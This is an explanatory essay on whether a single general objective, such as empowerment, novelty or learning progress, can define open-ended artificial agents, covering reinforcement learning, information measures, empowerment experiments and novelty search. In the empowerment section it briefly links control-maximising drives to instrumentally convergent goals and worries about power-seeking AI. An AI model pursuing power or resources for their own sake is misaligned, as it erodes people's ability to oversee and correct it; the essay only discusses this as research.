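# Can a general objective such as maximising agency or novelty define open-ended artificial agents?

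## What a general objective for an open-ended agent would have to do

An open-ended agent is a program or robot that keeps producing new and learnable behaviour or results, with no final task that ends the process. Most artificial agents are not open-ended. Once a program has mastered Go, for example, its designers have no reason to keep training it. Children, by contrast, keep finding things to learn after each success, and evolution has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years.

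In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) trace the term "open-ended learning" back to 1969, when Reader argued that a human intellect can master an endless range of tasks, so a machine could match it only by learning endlessly too. By the early 2000s, researchers were working on the subject in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Simulated evolution kept settling into a fixed point or a cycle, and they asked under what conditions it would continue to produce novel forms. More than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022, but very few tried to define it.

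One proposal is to give such an agent a general objective, a single quantity that it maximises in every environment and whose definition names no particular task. Candidates include the agent's control over its future, the novelty of what it finds and the amount it learns. This has a practical appeal because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, nobody can write rewards in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate. Some critics reply that human judgement must determine what counts as worthwhile, and others that no single fixed quantity is enough.

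### Why a task reward runs out

Most of these proposals come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A designer describes the situations the agent can be in (the states), the things it can do in each (the actions), and a reward, the number the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because somebody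 then has to rescue it. It learns from these rewards when to search and when to recharge, without the designer having to specify either.

The agent maximises its return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The textbook's convention is to treat a finished task as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. An agent that receives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and then zeros forever has an undiscounted return of 3 when it starts and 0 when it finishes, and from the finish every policy has a return of 0. This is harmless in a simulator, where the program resets. But for a robot still standing in a room after the job, sitting still, wandering about and dismantling the furniture all have the same return.

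Rewarding the agent for being at the goal does not help much. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) considers a maze with a reward at its end point, where the game continues after the agent arrives. A reward-maximising agent stays there to keep collecting the reward, since staying is worth 10 in the numbers above. Given the chance, it will retrace the winning path repeatedly. The agent ends up either indifferent or repeating itself, and in either case it has no reason to look for anything new.

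A fixed reward can sustain endless learning if the environment is inexhaustible with respect to that reward. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) assume that a reward function captures all of an agent's purposes, and they still describe problems in which learning never stops. They regard any agent as searching through a set of simpler policies, switching from one to another as its experience grows. A problem is continual when, whatever happens, the best available agents never settle on one of these policies for good. This can happen because a small agent in a large world may have no policy within reach that is good enough to keep. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning for deployed systems, describes this condition as the absence of any reachable optimal policy. Someone who proposes one objective for every environment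 cannot assume that each environment will be inexhaustible with respect to it.

A more basic doubt concerns the reward hypothesis, stated in Sutton and Barto's textbook, that maximising an expected sum of rewards can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report a later result that this holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires that any two outcomes can be compared, even a walk on the beach and breakfast. Anyone who thinks some goods are incomparable has to give up that view before writing any reward, general or not.

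### Reward from the agent's own experience

Intrinsic motivation is reward that a designer computes from the agent's own experience, such as surprise or control, rather than from success at an assigned task. A simple version gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent sees a pattern and 0 every time after that. An agent that sees patterns A, B, A and C receives 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. The reward for A drops from 1 to 0 because it depends on what the agent has already seen.

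Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use this dependence to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward. An extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function that takes no account of the agent's previous experience. They borrow an example from psychology, in which one student does mathematics homework out of interest and a classmate does it for the grade. The distinction does not depend on where the signal arises, so hunger counts as extrinsic even though it arises inside the body, because its purpose is to get food.

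The two kinds of motivation also fade differently. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, but Baldassarre (2019) observes in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* that the motivation to acquire a particular piece of knowledge tends to disappear for good once the agent has it. This pushes the agent to learn new things, but it also means that an intrinsic reward can run out. If the world contains only the patterns A, B and C, the simple reward above is zero after the third discovery, and the agent is in the same position as the can-collecting robot would be with no cans left.

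Gershman's own proposal rewards the agent for doing better than it expected. The agent maximises V − V̂, where V is the return it can actually get from pursuing a goal and V̂ is the return it currently estimates. If the end of the maze is worth 10 and the agent's estimate is 6, the difference is 4. Once the agent has learnt the true value, the difference is 0 and the goal is, in Gershman's phrase, "played out". Subtracting a fixed estimate doesn't change which route through the maze is best. It does affect behaviour when the agent uses the same quantity to choose its next goal, because goals that are too easy or too hard score zero or less. The agent may not know the best policy for a goal it has never tried, so Gershman suggests that it use a substitute, such as the best policy for its current goal.

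Designers often use a weighted sum of a task reward and an intrinsic reward to help an agent explore when the task seldom gives reward. A general objective in the strict sense gives the task reward a weight of zero. If an agent finishes a video game faster with a curiosity bonus, that shows curiosity helps it finish the game, but it may show little about what the agent would do if curiosity were its only reward.

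### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards come in units of information. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally likely outcomes have 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

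Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Take a lamp with an on-button and an off-button, and an agent that presses each half the time. If the lamp always obeys, someone who knows which button the agent pressed knows the state of the lamp, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. If the lamp obeys nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53. A lamp that ignores the buttons gives 0.

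The mutual information also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent only ever presses "on", the obedient lamp is always lit, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is 0, even though the agent could have turned the lamp off. The lamp's purpose has no effect on the result, so an obedient lamp over an operating table and one in an empty cupboard both come to 1 bit.

### Three questions in the word "define"

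The claim that a quantity defines an open-ended agent can mean that the quantity specifies what open-endedness is, that an agent which maximises it will behave in an open-ended way, or that it picks out behaviour worth having. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Selection for reproductive fitness has produced the whole variety of living things, so it has a better record of producing open-ended results than anything in a computer. But leaving many offspring doesn't describe open-endedness, since a bacterium that has barely changed in a very long time can do it too. Similarly, Gershman remarks that even if all biological intelligence arose from natural selection, this does little to explain what makes behaviour intelligent.

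Most definitions of open-endedness describe the output of a process, not something an agent should maximise. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define it through novelty and learnability relative to an observer, the person or model for whom a result counts as new. Sigaud and colleagues require only that a process keep producing, from time to time and for ever, elements that an observer finds novel, and they concede that many researchers have more than this in mind. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies for ever without gaining any information that improves its performance.

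Experiments can test whether maximising an objective produces open-ended behaviour. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) claims to be the first, after decades of research on agents that maximise control, to show an algorithm doing so in large, difficult settings where survival and gathering resources become hard. If the claim holds up, it would be good evidence that a drive for control can generate rich behaviour. It would not show that open-endedness means maximising control, or that anyone should want an agent that gathers resources for no further purpose.

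Worth is the hardest of the three to test. Baldassarre notes that intrinsic motivations benefit an agent later, when it uses its knowledge for something else. He suggests dividing the agent's life into two phases, and a robotics competition called REAL adopted the idea. A simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first played freely with some objects, without goals or rewards, and the organisers then asked it to recreate particular arrangements of them. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but the organisers chose the arrangements, so the standard of worth came from them and not from whatever the robot had been maximising. An agent could also do well on novelty and learnability by endlessly designing wallpaper that nobody would use, with each pattern following a slightly subtler rule than the last. Its activity would lack meaningfulness, which means mattering to someone, as distinct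 from being new, controllable or learnable.

### Four rooms

A small invented example illustrates the differences. Each morning an agent stands in a hub. It can wait there or enter one of four rooms, whose door then locks until the next morning. It can visit at most one room a day, so any objective it maximises has to rank the rooms.

| Room | What the agent's actions do | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
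| Switch room | Each of four actions has its own effect | Four distinct outcomes, one for each action |
| Noise room | Nothing | The room shows one of 16 patterns at random, all equally likely |
| Sequence room | Nothing | The room shows 16 patterns in a fixed order that the agent does not know at first |
| Help room | One of four actions helps a person, and the other three do nothing | The person gets help or does not |

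Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for bringing about all four outcomes in the switch room. After that, the reward is 0 whether the agent enters a room or waits, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to open a door.

A general objective can break the tie, but the result depends on the objective. The noise room and the sequence room look much alike to a newcomer, since both show unpredictable patterns and neither responds to the agent's actions, but the agent can learn only the sequence. The switch room and the help room do respond, and the switch room offers more distinct effects. The help room is the only one where anything happens to somebody else, and an objective that counts distinguishable outcomes counts the help as one more outcome.

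Larger environments have the same traps. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that seek prediction errors can get stuck watching a source of noise, and agents that seek control can get stuck with a controllable object that has many states, much as some people get stuck on computer games. As part of a research agenda, the paper conjectures that the problem affects every information-based reward and that changing the agent alone will probably not solve it.

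An open-ended process cannot take place in the four rooms, because they have a finite number of outcomes and an agent that keeps exploring will exhaust them. The rooms can still show which door a given objective leads an agent to choose, and whether that choice changes as the agent learns.

### Who holds what

Researchers who favour control want an agent to maximise its empowerment, roughly its capacity to bring about many different futures reliably, because they think this is useful whatever the agent later has to do. Salge, Glackin and Polani set out the idea in *Empowerment* (2013). Ringstrom proposes a layered version in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, and *Agent-centric learning* (2025) proposes applying the idea to the agent's own internal representations. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search has the agent look for outcomes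 unlike those it has already met, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) recasts adaptation in general as a search of this kind. Schmidhuber and, more recently, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) prioritise learning, which they measure by how much more compactly the agent comes to describe its experience.

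Zhang, Faldor and their respective colleagues would let human judgement decide what an agent learns next, using a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) as a substitute for people. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that agents of this type accept the model's judgements without checking them against what people actually select. Stanley and Lehman doubt that any fixed objective is enough, in a 2015 book that *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) cites in support of its own view, and so do Weinbaum and Veitas in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). Gershman partly shares this doubt but concedes that a rule for choosing objectives looks very much like another objective. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the agent still maximises empowerment, but it maximises the control of the person it assists instead of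 its own, without trying to guess what that person wants.

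## Maximising control over the future

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed that an agent with no task should seek out situations in which it has a lot of control over what happens next. They called their measure of this control empowerment, defined as the largest mutual information the agent could create between its actions and the states it can later observe.

Salge, Glackin and Polani open their review, *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and they can decide this without imagining the rest of their lives either way. They would also rather be free than in prison. In both cases they prefer to be prepared. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who faces a penalty, knows nothing about the kicker, and stands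 in the middle of the goal because either side is within reach from there.

The argument for empowerment is that control helps with almost any goal, so an agent that doesn't yet know its goal can get ready by gaining control. *Agent-centric learning* connects this with instrumentally convergent goals, which are worth pursuing on the way to very different ends. Someone who makes paperclips and someone who explores galaxies both need energy, though neither may value it for its own sake. (The same observation lies behind worries about power-seeking AI.)

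Control also motivates an agent for longer than novelty does, because a reward for new patterns runs out, while the ability to switch a lamp on and off is as valuable on the hundredth day as on the first. Control is always measured in bits, so the same formula applies to very different agents. Klyubin and his co-authors mentioned money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

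They also had a biological argument. Natural selection gives sparse feedback, so evolution can't tailor an organism's behaviour to every situation it will meet. It may instead have equipped organisms with a few general drives that usually help them survive, much as pain makes an animal leave a fire without any thought of death. According to the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, organisms with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, whether or not they calculate it. Salge and his co-authors say that the work they review does not settle the hypothesis, but *Agent-centric learning* cites later studies of human behaviour that support it.

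### Measuring control in bits

For an agent in state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all distributions p(a),

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of each action. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity. It is the most information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line each time the line carries a signal. Here the sender is the agent now, the receiver is the same agent later, and the line is the world in between.

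Empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's habits, because it is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent that only ever presses "on" still has an empowerment of 1 bit over a lamp that always responds to its "on" and "off" buttons, because it could have pressed each button half the time, even if it never does.

If every action has a single certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. To look further ahead, a designer picks a horizon of n steps and treats each sequence of n actions as one action. The review *Empowerment* illustrates this with a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. With a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell to 5.52 in the best, because the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst and 46 from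 the best. Cells with high scores also tend to be closer on average to everywhere else in the maze, even though the calculation covers only five steps. It would leave out a cliff six steps away, and nobody knows in general when such a local measure will reflect the wider world.

Empowerment depends on an agent's sensors as well as its actions. In another of the review's examples, an agent moves on an open grid that contains a box. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the box has no effect on empowerment. So the designer's choice of sensors partly determines which situations count as giving control. Definitions of agency also depend on this kind of frame of reference.

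A designer can also give an agent so much power that empowerment no longer guides its actions, a problem the review calls the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In the small maze, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps can reach any of the 100 cells from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, wherever it stands, and it has no reason to move. The same problem arises if its sensors record every action it has ever taken, since every sequence of actions then has a distinguishable result.

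Exact computation soon becomes impossible as action sequences get longer. Five actions give 3,125 sequences of length 5 and about 30 billion of length 15. If the world is noisy, the agent also needs the probability of each result under each sequence. The standard method then starts with all sequences equally likely, works out how distinctive each one's results are, shifts probability towards the sequences with more distinctive results, and repeats. In continuous worlds, a noiseless real number can have unlimited digits and so carry unlimited information, so the designer has to assume some noise and some limit on the strength of the agent's actions.

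These assumptions can change what the agent does. In the review's simulations of a pendulum, an agent that always takes the step with the highest expected empowerment typically swings the pendulum up and balances it. A human observer would probably guess that this was the goal. With a stronger motor, the agent may leave the pendulum hanging, because the motor can move it from there to all the relevant positions without any skill.

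### When control matches a human goal

Jung and colleagues give a more elaborate example of high empowerment coinciding with something people want. A simulated taxi moves around a 5-by-5 grid, where a passenger wants to get from one marked cell to another. The researchers computed three-step empowerment for every state without specifying the taxi's task. Empowerment was high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. A designer would have picked these places as subgoals for the taxi.

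Less encouragingly, the match arises because picking up the passenger has an effect that the taxi couldn't produce elsewhere. Delivery has a bigger effect, because the simulation then resets and puts the taxi back in the centre of the grid. The calculation doesn't include the passenger's wish to arrive. If a horn worked in only one corner and the taxi's sensors registered the sound, empowerment could rise there too.

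Salge and his co-authors acknowledge the general limitation that an agent that maximises empowerment will not look for a state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered. At the time of their review, they regarded how to add such goals as a fully open question.

### The agent that stays in the hub

In the four rooms introduced earlier, an agent starts each morning in a hub and can enter at most one room a day. If its sensors show which room it is in and what has happened there, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the switch room and 0 in the noise and sequence rooms, where its actions have no effect. Learning the sequence doesn't raise its empowerment. In the help room, its empowerment is 1 bit because there are two distinguishable results, help or no help.

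From the hub, the agent can choose a room and then an action. Over these two moves it can bring about four results in the switch room, one in each of the rooms that ignore it, and two in the help room:

log₂(4 + 1 + 1 + 2) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The noise room counts once, despite its 16 patterns, because the agent can choose to be there but can't choose the pattern. The agent can also wait in the hub, and having this option can't lower the total because the agent can always give it a probability of zero.

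An agent that seeks out states with high empowerment therefore stays in the hub, where it has 3 bits, compared with at most 2 in any room. The comparison comes out the same every time, so the agent has more options than it would have anywhere else but never uses any of them. The review describes the same behaviour in the maze, where an agent that always steps towards higher empowerment climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. According to the review, this is not a malfunction, because empowerment is for identifying good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work and was never designed to make it explore. But an open-ended agent has to keep doing things, so something else must get it out of the hub.

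Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem. With a horizon of one move, an agent in the hub can wait or go through any of four doors. That gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the hub still scores highest. If the horizon extends to the end of tomorrow, the agent will have returned to the hub by morning whatever it does today. Provided that its sensors tomorrow keep no trace of today, all of today's choices then have the same score, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

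A designer could reward changes in empowerment instead of its level. Entering the switch room then gives a reward of −1 bit, and returning to the hub the next morning gives +1 bit. The rewards over any round trip sum to zero, because they add up to the final level minus the initial one. If later rewards are discounted with γ = 0.9, the trip is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and the agent again prefers to stay. Rewarding only increases is worse. The agent's best plan would be to spend every day in one of the two rooms where its actions have no effect, because it would collect 3 bits on coming out each morning.

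Gains give the agent a reason to act if it can permanently increase its options, for example by finding a key to a fifth room or building something. This isn't possible in the four rooms, but it is in many other environments.

### Building bridges and avoiding lava

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent into a small three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, including moving, picking up a block and putting it down, and it looked 15 steps ahead. Because there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, it simulated only 1,000 random sequences from the state that each possible next action led to, and counted the different locations where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count. Salge and colleagues gave the agent an exact model of the world,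 so it had nothing to learn. Only its location counted, so empowerment here amounted to mobility.

In the first experiment, Salge and colleagues gave the same rule to agents with three kinds of body. Each started on top of five layers of earth in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. An agent that could fly dug out the blocks in the middle, which were in its way. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was. Digging down would have trapped it, but its count of reachable locations still included the places it could have dug to. Like the agent in the hub, it had a high score that depended on options it never used. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only the states from which an agent could return.

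In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and a climbing agent started on the smaller side. The agent usually picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It had no goal of reaching the other side, but carrying a block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of locations it could reach.

The agent also avoided dying, although it received no penalty for death. If it touched lava, its commands would no longer have any effect, so it could reach only one location and its empowerment would be log₂ 1 = 0. In a third experiment, the lava spread across the surface from one corner. Some agents built an island, others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and a few contained the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 observed runs.

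Salge and colleagues concede that a large negative reward for touching lava would also have kept an agent away from it, but argue that such an agent would have had no further reason to dig tunnels or build bridges, whereas one general quantity produced all of this behaviour. This is good evidence for control as a motivation in a world the agent understands perfectly, but weaker evidence for open-endedness. The worlds were tiny, and in the typical climbing run they describe, the agent stopped improving its position after about 700 turns and more or less stayed at the top of its staircase. Some agents on islands stood on a single block and did nothing. Part of the variety in behaviour came from random sampling, which made the agent's estimates noisy and helped it leave places where an exact calculation would have kept it.

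### Ringstrom's case against reward

Ringstrom argues that open-ended agency should be formalised as maximising gains in hierarchical empowerment, which means control at the level of whole goals as well as single actions. He holds that maximising reward is not enough because a lifelong agent faces control problems that are too complex. His earlier paper, *Reward is not Necessary* (2022), describes an agent with a simulated physiology that gets stuck in a death state if it fails to carry out the right plans. The agent chooses plans by their valence, which is how much following them would change its empowerment. Ringstrom presents it as a proof of principle that a self-preserving agent can work without a reward signal.

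The argument is more developed in Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a honey badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst on the way, and needs a key to get through a mountain pass. A conventional designer would write one reward function over every combination of position, hydration and possessions. Ringstrom and Schrater object that such a function is hard to write and that the values computed from it are brittle if the world changes. They add that summing rewards destroys information. An expected total of 5 could mean a certain reward of 5, or a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of dying of thirst with nothing. Finally, a reward function gives the agent no way to work out why anything matters to it.

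Their replacement starts with goals and constraints. For each goal, the agent finds the policy with the best chance of reaching it before violating a constraint. That chance, κ, is the probability of succeeding now, plus the probability of neither succeeding nor failing now times κ at the next state. Suppose that at each step the badger has a 0.2 chance of finding honey and, independently, a 0.9 chance of staying alive. Then κ = 0.18 + 0.72κ, which gives κ ≈ 0.64. The agent also records where and when each policy is likely to succeed or fail, and can join these records to predict the outcome of a long plan.

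The agent uses empowerment to choose among goals. It treats each goal-reaching policy as one action and computes its empowerment over sequences of policies. A horizon of three can then cover "fetch the key, drink at the lake, deliver the honey", which may take hundreds of ordinary steps. The key's value is the agent's empowerment with the key minus its empowerment without it. In a small gridworld, Ringstrom and Schrater found that the key had value only near the door when the horizon was three ordinary moves, but had value everywhere when the horizon was three goals.

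This improves on a short horizon and explains why an agent might want a tool before it has a use for it, but an agent that has found all the keys will still prefer to wait in the hub. A plan's score is the empowerment expected at its end minus the agent's current empowerment. Current empowerment is the same for every plan, so the agent always chooses the plan with the highest expected final empowerment, as it would without the subtraction.

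Thirst changes this a little. If the hub had no water, an agent that waited there would lose control over its body and eventually all control, so it would have to go out and drink. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) builds on a similar idea, starting from agents that are part of their own environment and tend towards death. It identifies Nietzsche's will to power with maximising empowerment, and considers whether such agents could come to care for themselves and for others. Needs like these keep an agent busy, but going out to drink every afternoon only maintains the control it already has. For open-ended behaviour, the agent would also have to keep discovering new things to control.

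The objections to hand-written reward functions are stronger than the general case against reward. An agent that chooses the plan with the largest gain in empowerment is still maximising one number, which it computes from its own model instead of receiving it from outside. Ringstrom and Schrater also allow that reward maximisation could in principle lead an agent to develop the structures they recommend, though they doubt that current neural networks will find them. Their results are mostly mathematical, with small worked examples, and they list several unsolved problems: the search through sequences of goals can still grow exponentially, the resulting policies can be overly cautious, and they give no method for finding the best plan that adapts to chance events along the way.

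### Control over one's own knowledge

A different response is to change what the agent controls. *Agent-centric learning* points out that an agent that maximises control over its surroundings can become too well adapted to them. In Minecraft, it might build a wooden fortress that suits a forest perfectly but is useless once the agent moves to a desert. An agent that had instead developed its knowledge of materials and building techniques could build a shelter in either place.

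The paper therefore proposes representational empowerment. The agent has a library of knowledge, Z, for instance a set of short programs, and a set of operations, ω, with which it can combine, generalise or alter them. The objective is

max I(ω; Z′ | Z) = max [H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)],

where Z′ is the library after the operations. The first term is large if the agent can turn its library into many different ones, and the second is small if it can predict which one it will get. Four operations that reliably produce four different libraries are worth 2 bits, just like the switches. If the results bear no relation to the operations, the value is 0.

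The paper's main illustration is an agent that learns to play melodies. The agent merges a program that moves a tune up and another that moves it down into a single program with a direction. It also combines a program for arpeggios with one for repetition. A huge neural network that could generate any melody would score badly, because small changes to the network would change the tune wildly.

Both illustrations are hypothetical, and the paper offers the idea as a new perspective. The idea also relies on tasks more than is apparent from the formula. A new program becomes a candidate for the library because it has already proved useful in some task, and a separate part of the agent then uses the library to earn ordinary task rewards. Without that filter, a library of nonsense programs that the agent could rearrange in a thousand predictable ways would score about 10 bits. The agent could keep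 rearranging them for ever, which would repeat the hub problem inside the agent.

Maximising control may also limit an agent's ability to learn. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a talk in which David Abel defined plasticity, roughly the influence of what an agent observes on what it does, as the exact mirror image of empowerment. He proved that no agent can maximise both at once. An open-ended agent has to let its discoveries change it. If Abel's definitions accurately capture control and this capacity for change, an agent that maximised its control would give up some of that capacity.

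### Adding curiosity

Since maximising control gives an agent no reason to explore, one remedy is to add a motive that does, such as curiosity. The review *Empowerment* already describes empowerment as a complement to curiosity, and Kapelko's 2026 preprint combines the two in a definition of agency.

The four rooms show what such a combination could achieve. An agent that has never been in the switch room doesn't know what the switches do. If its model treats the results as random, it will estimate its empowerment there at about 0 bits, and it can't distinguish a room it can't control from one it doesn't yet understand. A curiosity reward for new outcomes would lead it to go in and try the switches, and its estimate would then rise to the correct 2 bits. Its estimate for the hub would rise too, because the hub leads to the switches.

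Jung and colleagues instead used empowerment to choose which parts of the environment their agent explored next while it was still learning how that environment worked. They found that the agent could quickly discover the natural goal of a control problem without sampling the whole environment.

A combined objective needs a rule for weighing novelty against control. If novelty counts for too little, the agent never leaves the hub. If it counts for a lot, the agent visits every room until the novelty runs out, then returns to the hub to wait. In a world with endless things to discover, it might alternate between exploring and consolidating indefinitely. This depends on how the designer measures novelty, since a poor measure could keep the agent in the noise room.

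## Maximising novelty

Unlike an agent that maximises control, an agent that seeks novelty has a reason to leave the hub. Novelty is how much an outcome differs from earlier ones, under a chosen way of describing outcomes. An agent can pursue it without knowing what any outcome is good for. Some researchers argue that seeking novelty can be a better way to reach a goal than aiming at the goal directly.

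This can happen when a goal is deceptive, meaning that the steps that seem to lead towards it end somewhere else. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person first has to push their fingers further in. A program that kept only the attempts that moved the fingers outwards would discard this inward push.

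A simulated two-legged robot learning to walk is a similar case. At first it falls over whatever it does. If a designer rewards distance, the early attempts that fall the furthest score best. An attempt that swings the legs may fall on the spot and score badly, even though walking depends on that motion. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones. Rewarding novelty preserves them, because once the robot has fallen over in every simple way, it has to stay upright for longer to do anything new.

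### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008) turned this idea into an algorithm called novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Like other evolutionary algorithms, it keeps a population of candidates and makes altered copies of those with the highest scores, but it scores candidates only on how unusual their behaviour is.

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this could be the point where it stopped. The program runs each candidate and compares its description with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

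ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where x is the candidate's description and μ₁ to μₖ are the descriptions closest to it. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, and one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25.

The program copies and alters the highest scorers, and adds any candidate that scores above a set threshold to the archive. Stopping in a corner of the maze may earn a high score early on, but the score falls as more robots stop there. Without an archive, the population could drift back and forth between two corners, because each would count as new again once the robots had left it. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

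In their 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. They ran the same algorithm with three scores: the novelty of the robot's stopping point, its straight-line closeness to the goal, and a random number. The table shows how many runs produced a robot able to reach the goal.

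| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with 56,000 when rewarding closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, a robot must first go through areas much further from the goal, and rewarding closeness worked no better than scoring robots at random. A designer could have avoided the dead ends by measuring distance along the corridors rather than in a straight line, but that requires already knowing the way through the maze.

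Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage for novelty in the walking task. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.0 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance.

Novelty search mostly failed once the robot could leave the maze. Every stopping place on the open ground outside was new, so a robot could score well without learning to navigate corridors. The walls of the closed maze had made novelty useful, because a robot eventually had to learn to get round them to stop anywhere new. Rewarding closeness to the goal was no better in the open maze, since the two methods' success counts, 5 and 2 in 100 runs, did not differ significantly.

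These are old experiments in small worlds, and Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive. The results are convincing evidence that searching for novelty can beat pursuing a sensible-looking objective, but they don't show how often it will. Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better".

### Counts, coverage and prediction error

Novelty search scores an agent's whole attempt, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs a reward at each step. One option is to give the agent a bonus such as 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has visited the current state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a large world, the agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, so designers use a model that estimates how often it has visited similar ones.

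*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) instead maximises the entropy of the states an agent visits. If there are four states, the entropy is 0 bits when the agent spends all its time in one and 2 bits when it divides its time equally among them. The agent follows a policy drawn at random from a collection. The algorithm estimates how often the policies in the collection visit each state, and gives rarer states a higher reward. It then trains a new policy on that reward, adds it to the collection with a small weight, and repeats. Hazan and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the maximum entropy if it can estimate the visits accurately and find a nearly optimal policy for each reward.

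A count bonus depends on the agent's past and shrinks as the agent gains experience. To maximise state entropy, the agent has to keep dividing its time among many states, even if it already knows its world perfectly.

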